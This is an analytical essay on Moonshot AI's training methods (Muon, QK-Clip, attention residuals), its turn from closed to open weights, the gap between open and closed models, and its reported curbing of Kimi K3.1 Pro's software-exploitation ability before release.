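Moonshot's main tool for learning more from each token was Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns each training error into small changes to the model's parameters. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes with each parameter. For about a decade most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW, which changes a parameter w as follows:

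w ← w − η m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each parameter gets its own calculation. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix. It adds up recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain patterns of change and Σ contains the strength of each pattern. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so that every pattern gets about the same strength.

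A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the difference. Suppose the accumulated gradient is

M = [5.05, 4.95; 4.95, 5.05],

with a semicolon between the rows. This is the sum of a strong pattern (strength 10) that treats the two inputs alike and a weak one (strength 0.1) that tells them apart. If the gradients are steady, Adam makes all four steps about equally large, which gives [1, 1; 1, 1], and the weak pattern disappears. Muon gives [1, 0; 0, 1], which contains both patterns at strength 1. A model trained with Muon can therefore learn more from patterns that produce only a faint gradient, though some faint patterns are just noise.

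Jordan's group had shown that this worked in small models. For larger ones, Moonshot made Muon gradually shrink the parameters, as AdamW does, and rescaled its steps to match the size of AdamW's.

Muon then caused a new problem in attention, where the model multiplies a "query" from one token by a "key" from another to score how relevant they are to each other. The model takes the exponential of each score, so a lead of 10 gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of another. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, Muon drove the largest scores above 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. That model was about a twentieth the size of K2, whereas The AI Corner says the instability Yang's team met appeared only at full scale.

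Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). If S is above 100, it computes γ = 100/S and multiplies both the parameters that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √γ. If the largest score is 400, for example, γ is ¼, both sets of parameters are halved, and the same inputs give a score of 100. K2's largest scores stayed at 100 early in training and had fallen to a stable range after about 30% of the steps. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

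### Does Muon double the data?

Yang said that learning one piece of data with Muon was worth learning two with Adam. If so, K2 learned as much from its 15.5 trillion tokens as it would have from 31 trillion with Adam.

However, Moonshot's experiments measured computation. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same error in "compute-optimal" training, where developers choose the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the best mix usually increases both at about the same rate, so half the computation means about 29% fewer parameters and 29% fewer tokens. By that measure, K2's data would be equivalent to about 22 trillion tokens with AdamW.

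Yang's comparison keeps the model the same size, so AdamW has to make up the whole difference with data. It needs at least twice as many tokens, because adding only data can't take less compute than adding the best mix of data and parameters. His doubling therefore follows from Moonshot's result if that result also holds for K2, which is a big assumption. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that Moonshot tested Muon only at the compute-optimal ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter. Moonshot trained K2 on about 475 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. The comparison is rough because the ratio of 20 comes from models without experts, but the conditions were clearly different.

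Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned each optimizer separately and counted the tokens needed to reach the same error. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. At 1.1 times, K2's training tokens would be equivalent to about 17 trillion tokens with AdamW. They also found that changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed, so a new optimizer may seem twice as good only because the optimizer it was compared with was badly tuned.

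Other tests have produced different estimates of the gain. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, which would make K2's data worth 17 to 18 trillion tokens. *Muon* (2025), a paper on mixture-of-experts models, supports Moonshot's claim. It found that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation, and that the advantage grew slightly with model size. But it reused AdamW's settings for Muon, a practice that Wen and colleagues criticise. Their own results don't settle the matter for K2 either, since their largest model was almost a thousand times smaller than K2. An advantage of 10% to 40% is better supported than a doubling, at least for small, well-tuned models.

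Saving data with Muon can also take more training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower error in all 20 paired tests with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the researchers compared results by training time. In the standard version of Muon, the optimizer's own calculations took more than half of that time. This overhead is usually much smaller at larger scale. *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts Muon's main extra step at 2% to 17% of training time. Other Chinese labs evidently think Muon is worth the extra time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu adopted it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek for V4.

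Moonshot also stretched its data by having a language model rewrite good texts in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly after training ten times on the original text, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions. For K2's training data, Moonshot rewrote each large collection of factual text at most twice. Some of the 15.5 trillion tokens therefore repeat the same facts, so K2 learned from fewer than 15.5 trillion tokens of independent human writing.

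### Is pretraining running out?

Yang's next target was the residual connection, a part of nearly every large model since 2015. Each layer normally adds its output to a running total, which it passes to the next layer, so later layers receive all the earlier outputs in one fixed mixture. Moonshot's "attention residuals" let each layer set how much weight to give each earlier output. Yang described this as ordinary attention turned by 90 degrees, since it looks back through the layers instead of the text. He put the overhead at 2%. When Moonshot announced the method in March 2026, it said the gain was equivalent to using 1.25 times as much computation, which would be well worth the overhead if it holds for much larger models.

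Moonshot claimed a bigger gain for Kimi K3, saying its overall scaling efficiency was about 2.5 times that of the previous generation, according to Zhang Xiaohui (2026) in *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途*. It is unclear from the statement whether that means computation, data or some combination, so nobody can add it to the gains from Muon or attention residuals. Moonshot also scaled up as it became more efficient, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as K2.

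These claims fit badly with Yang's November 2024 forecast that pretraining had at most one generation left. Moonshot announced gains from better training methods with both K2 and K3, and K3 came out 20 months after the forecast. But the figures are the company's own, and the K3 figure may include improvements outside pretraining.

Under scaling laws, each further cut in error takes more computation than the last, so a developer that only made its models bigger would get less and less for its money. Since 2025, Yang has argued for working on efficiency because better methods can offset some of these diminishing returns.

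### Four predictions from February 2024

Yang told Overseas Unicorn he was confident that "we" could reach models trained with 10²⁶ operations within a year. If he meant the whole industry, he was probably right, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ in February 2025. But Moonshot itself fell far short. Its K2 model appeared five months after his deadline and was trained with about a thirtieth as many operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so K2 needed about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴.

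He also thought that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation might go into generating its own training data, perhaps ten times as much as into training. He was right about the direction, because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. But Wen and colleagues note that pretraining made up more than 95% of the cost of DeepSeek's V3, and that the reinforcement learning for its successor R1 cost far less. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in Grok 4. That is a large shift in a few months, though still well short of ten to one. Labs publish too little about their 2026 models to show whether any has reached that ratio.

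He predicted that user data would overtake better base models but didn't say when, so the prediction can't have failed yet. Moonshot's own progress gives it little support so far, however. Bai and colleagues attribute K2's abilities to a better optimizer, a sparser design, rewritten text and simulated tasks, none of which requires a large number of users.

The fourth prediction was that in two to three years, between February 2026 and February 2027, AI would keep improving without new human data. Models can already improve in this way at mathematics and programming, where a program can check their attempts, but they still begin with pretraining on human text. In March 2026, Yang described a new stage of AI-led research in which models would invent their own tasks, define their own rewards and explore new designs. He spoke of most of this as still to come.

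## Why did he release Kimi K2 with open weights after arguing against it?

The most likely reason is that Moonshot had lost its lead. In February 2024, when Yang argued that a company with a leading model had little reason to publish it, Moonshot was the highest-valued of China's new model companies. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, DeepSeek had overtaken it with a model that anyone could download. Yang has since given broader reasons for openness. Moonshot has also kept publishing its best models as they have come closer to the American ones, which fits less well with his earlier argument.

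### The case against publishing

In the Periscope interview, Zhang Xiaojun asked whether a company could use open-source models instead of building its own. Yang replied that open source was behind closed source. When Zhang asked whether this might be temporary, Yang said, "It doesn't look like it at the moment" (translated).

He argued that open source no longer worked as it used to, because outsiders lacked the computation to test their contributions. A volunteer can test a bug fix for an ordinary program on a laptop, but testing an idea for a large model means training one. He expected closed companies to attract the talent and capital, and the market to consolidate around them. Yang thought it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to publish it. He thought laggards might publish theirs, since those models were worthless anyway, or might publish small models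 to disrupt the market.

He had given Overseas Unicorn another reason eight days earlier. He said Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was in an awkward position because its users were so scattered that it depended on improvements to the base model. He expected a lot from user data, as with the closed generator Midjourney, so this was a serious drawback.

The claim about outside contributions is the weakest part of the argument, because an outside contributor can be another well-funded company. Moonshot engineers told The Wire China that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model, which DeepSeek had already tested at great expense. The Muon optimizer came from a small outside group, and Moonshot paid for the large-scale tests itself. Published work saved Moonshot a lot of research in both cases.

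### The release and its licence

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day but kept its weights private. A month later Moonshot published Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and in the following months it released open models for images, audio and programming. These were fairly small, so they fitted Yang's remark about companies that publish small models. K2, released on 11 July 2025, was Moonshot's best model at the time.

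Moonshot released K2 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot charges no fee but added one condition. A commercial product built on K2 or a model derived from it must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

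These terms suit a company that wants recognition more than licence income. The risk is that others earn more from its models than it does. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which had built on Kimi K2.5. That was more than Moonshot's valuation at the time, though Cursor's value doesn't come only from Kimi.

### Yang's reasons and DeepSeek's effect

Yang argued for openness in a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, eight months after K2's release. He said that anyone could adopt Kimi's technical innovations, and that people could then form an ecosystem and advance the field together. According to Zhang Xiaohui's report in Chinese, he said open source lets every company, researcher and user access intelligence with a very low barrier to entry.

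According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he also said that open models such as K2.5 were becoming a standard because hardware makers often have to test their products on open models to prove that the products have improved. A chipmaker can run a published model on a new chip and measure the speed, which it can't do with a model that only its owner can run. Chipmakers that use Kimi as a test also have a reason to make it run well, which benefits Moonshot.

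Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, was blunter. He wrote on his blog shortly after K2's release that the first reason for publishing the weights was to gain a reputation, and that a closed K2 would have received far less attention. He added that outside developers had quickly adapted the model to other hardware, and that publishing weights forces a company to make the model itself good, since it can't hide weaknesses behind a carefully engineered product.

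Reporters and analysts attribute the change more to DeepSeek. According to The Wire China, Moonshot kept Kimi closed until DeepSeek became famous for cheap open models, and then began releasing its own. Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, told the publication that Moonshot had been one of the hottest companies of 2024 but lost momentum after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Kyle Chan of Princeton University said that once a leading company has done something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not".

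The dates support the reporters. Moonshot kept k1.5 closed on the day DeepSeek opened R1, and reversed that policy within about a month. Yang's speech does not explain why cheap access and a shared ecosystem became good reasons in February 2025 when they had not been in January. He had praised open models on the "First Push" podcast in 2024, but Moonshot did not act on that at the time.

Internal records could settle the question. Yang's reasons would deserve more weight if Moonshot was already planning to publish its main model before R1 appeared, while the reporters would be right if it planned to keep K2 closed and then changed its mind. No such records are public, so the best available test is whether Moonshot keeps publishing its models as it approaches the lead. A company that publishes only to win back attention should become less willing to do so.

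Moonshot has not yet had to choose whether to publish a model that leads overall. It released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world. *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, by Coutures, Drew and Holmes, reports that K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 was behind the best closed models on broader measures. Moonshot may still face the choice, because Zhang Xiaohui quotes a company letter that makes overtaking the leading international labs its most important goal.

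### Was Moonshot one of the laggards?

K2's release reversed Moonshot's policy, but it largely fits Yang's 2024 account of who publishes models and why. He had said that companies trailing their competitors might publish their models, and in 2025 Moonshot trailed the American labs in capability and DeepSeek in reputation.

His claim that a laggard's model is worthless doesn't fit what happened with K2. Moonshot sold access to the model while giving the weights away. The Wire China put its price at $3.10 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's standard model. Customers will pay for a model they could download because few of them can run it. K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and about 1.4 after heavy compression, according to Wen Zhou (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far more than an ordinary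 computer can handle. Moonshot's real competition comes from other hosting companies, which can offer the same model without having paid to train it.

Open weights may also have attracted customers who would avoid a closed Chinese service. A foreign company that does not want to send its data to Beijing can run K2 on its own servers or through a local host. Li reports that Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, adopted K2.5 for one of its services.

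### Have open models stayed behind?

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones, usually by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each open-weight model and the day that open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

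| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind, only a week less than Llama 3.1 had been when it came out five months after Yang's interview. Twelve of those 64 days were Moonshot's choice, because it had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October. The gap also grows between releases, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

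Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work.

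K3.1 Pro's rankings vary in the same way. When it came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open model had placed so high before. Wen Zhou reports that it came first among open models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which checks real users' sessions for corrections, complaints and failed commands.

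How open models stay so close to closed ones is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic called the method legitimate in general, but a problem when competitors use it to acquire other labs' capabilities quickly and cheaply, according to Fortune. If Moonshot's models rely heavily on distillation, they are close behind partly because the closed models came first, and distillation alone would not be enough to overtake them.

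Yang's point about scattered users may also prove right. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and treats the long-term gap as more about economics than ability. Moonshot can learn from people who use its own service, but not from those who run its weights elsewhere.

### When would a model be too dangerous to publish?

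During the Reddit session in November 2025, someone asked whether Moonshot would make a larger closed model. The team joked that it might if models became more dangerous. Yang answered questions alongside his co-founders Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, so the joke may not be his.

Moonshot faced a serious version of the question a year later. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

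Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. The removals therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released version was still much better at hacking than the model Moonshot had published in July.

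The company defends itself by saying that others are further ahead. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes it as saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

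This rule sets no upper limit on what an open model can do. If closed models become able to do something catastrophic, the rule would let Moonshot publish a model with the same ability soon afterwards. It also treats equally capable closed and open models as equally risky. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can also train back in any skills the developer removed.

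Those who favour openness reply that defenders need capable models too. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that few people examine, and that such abilities should spread gradually. This argument is reasonable where defenders can act on what they find, but weaker where attackers are faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned already public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

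Moonshot may not always be able to decide alone whether to release its weights. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws. Publishing weights makes them available abroad. If the final rules cover general-purpose models with these skills, Moonshot might have to remove much more from a future model than it did from K3.1 Pro, or keep that model closed.
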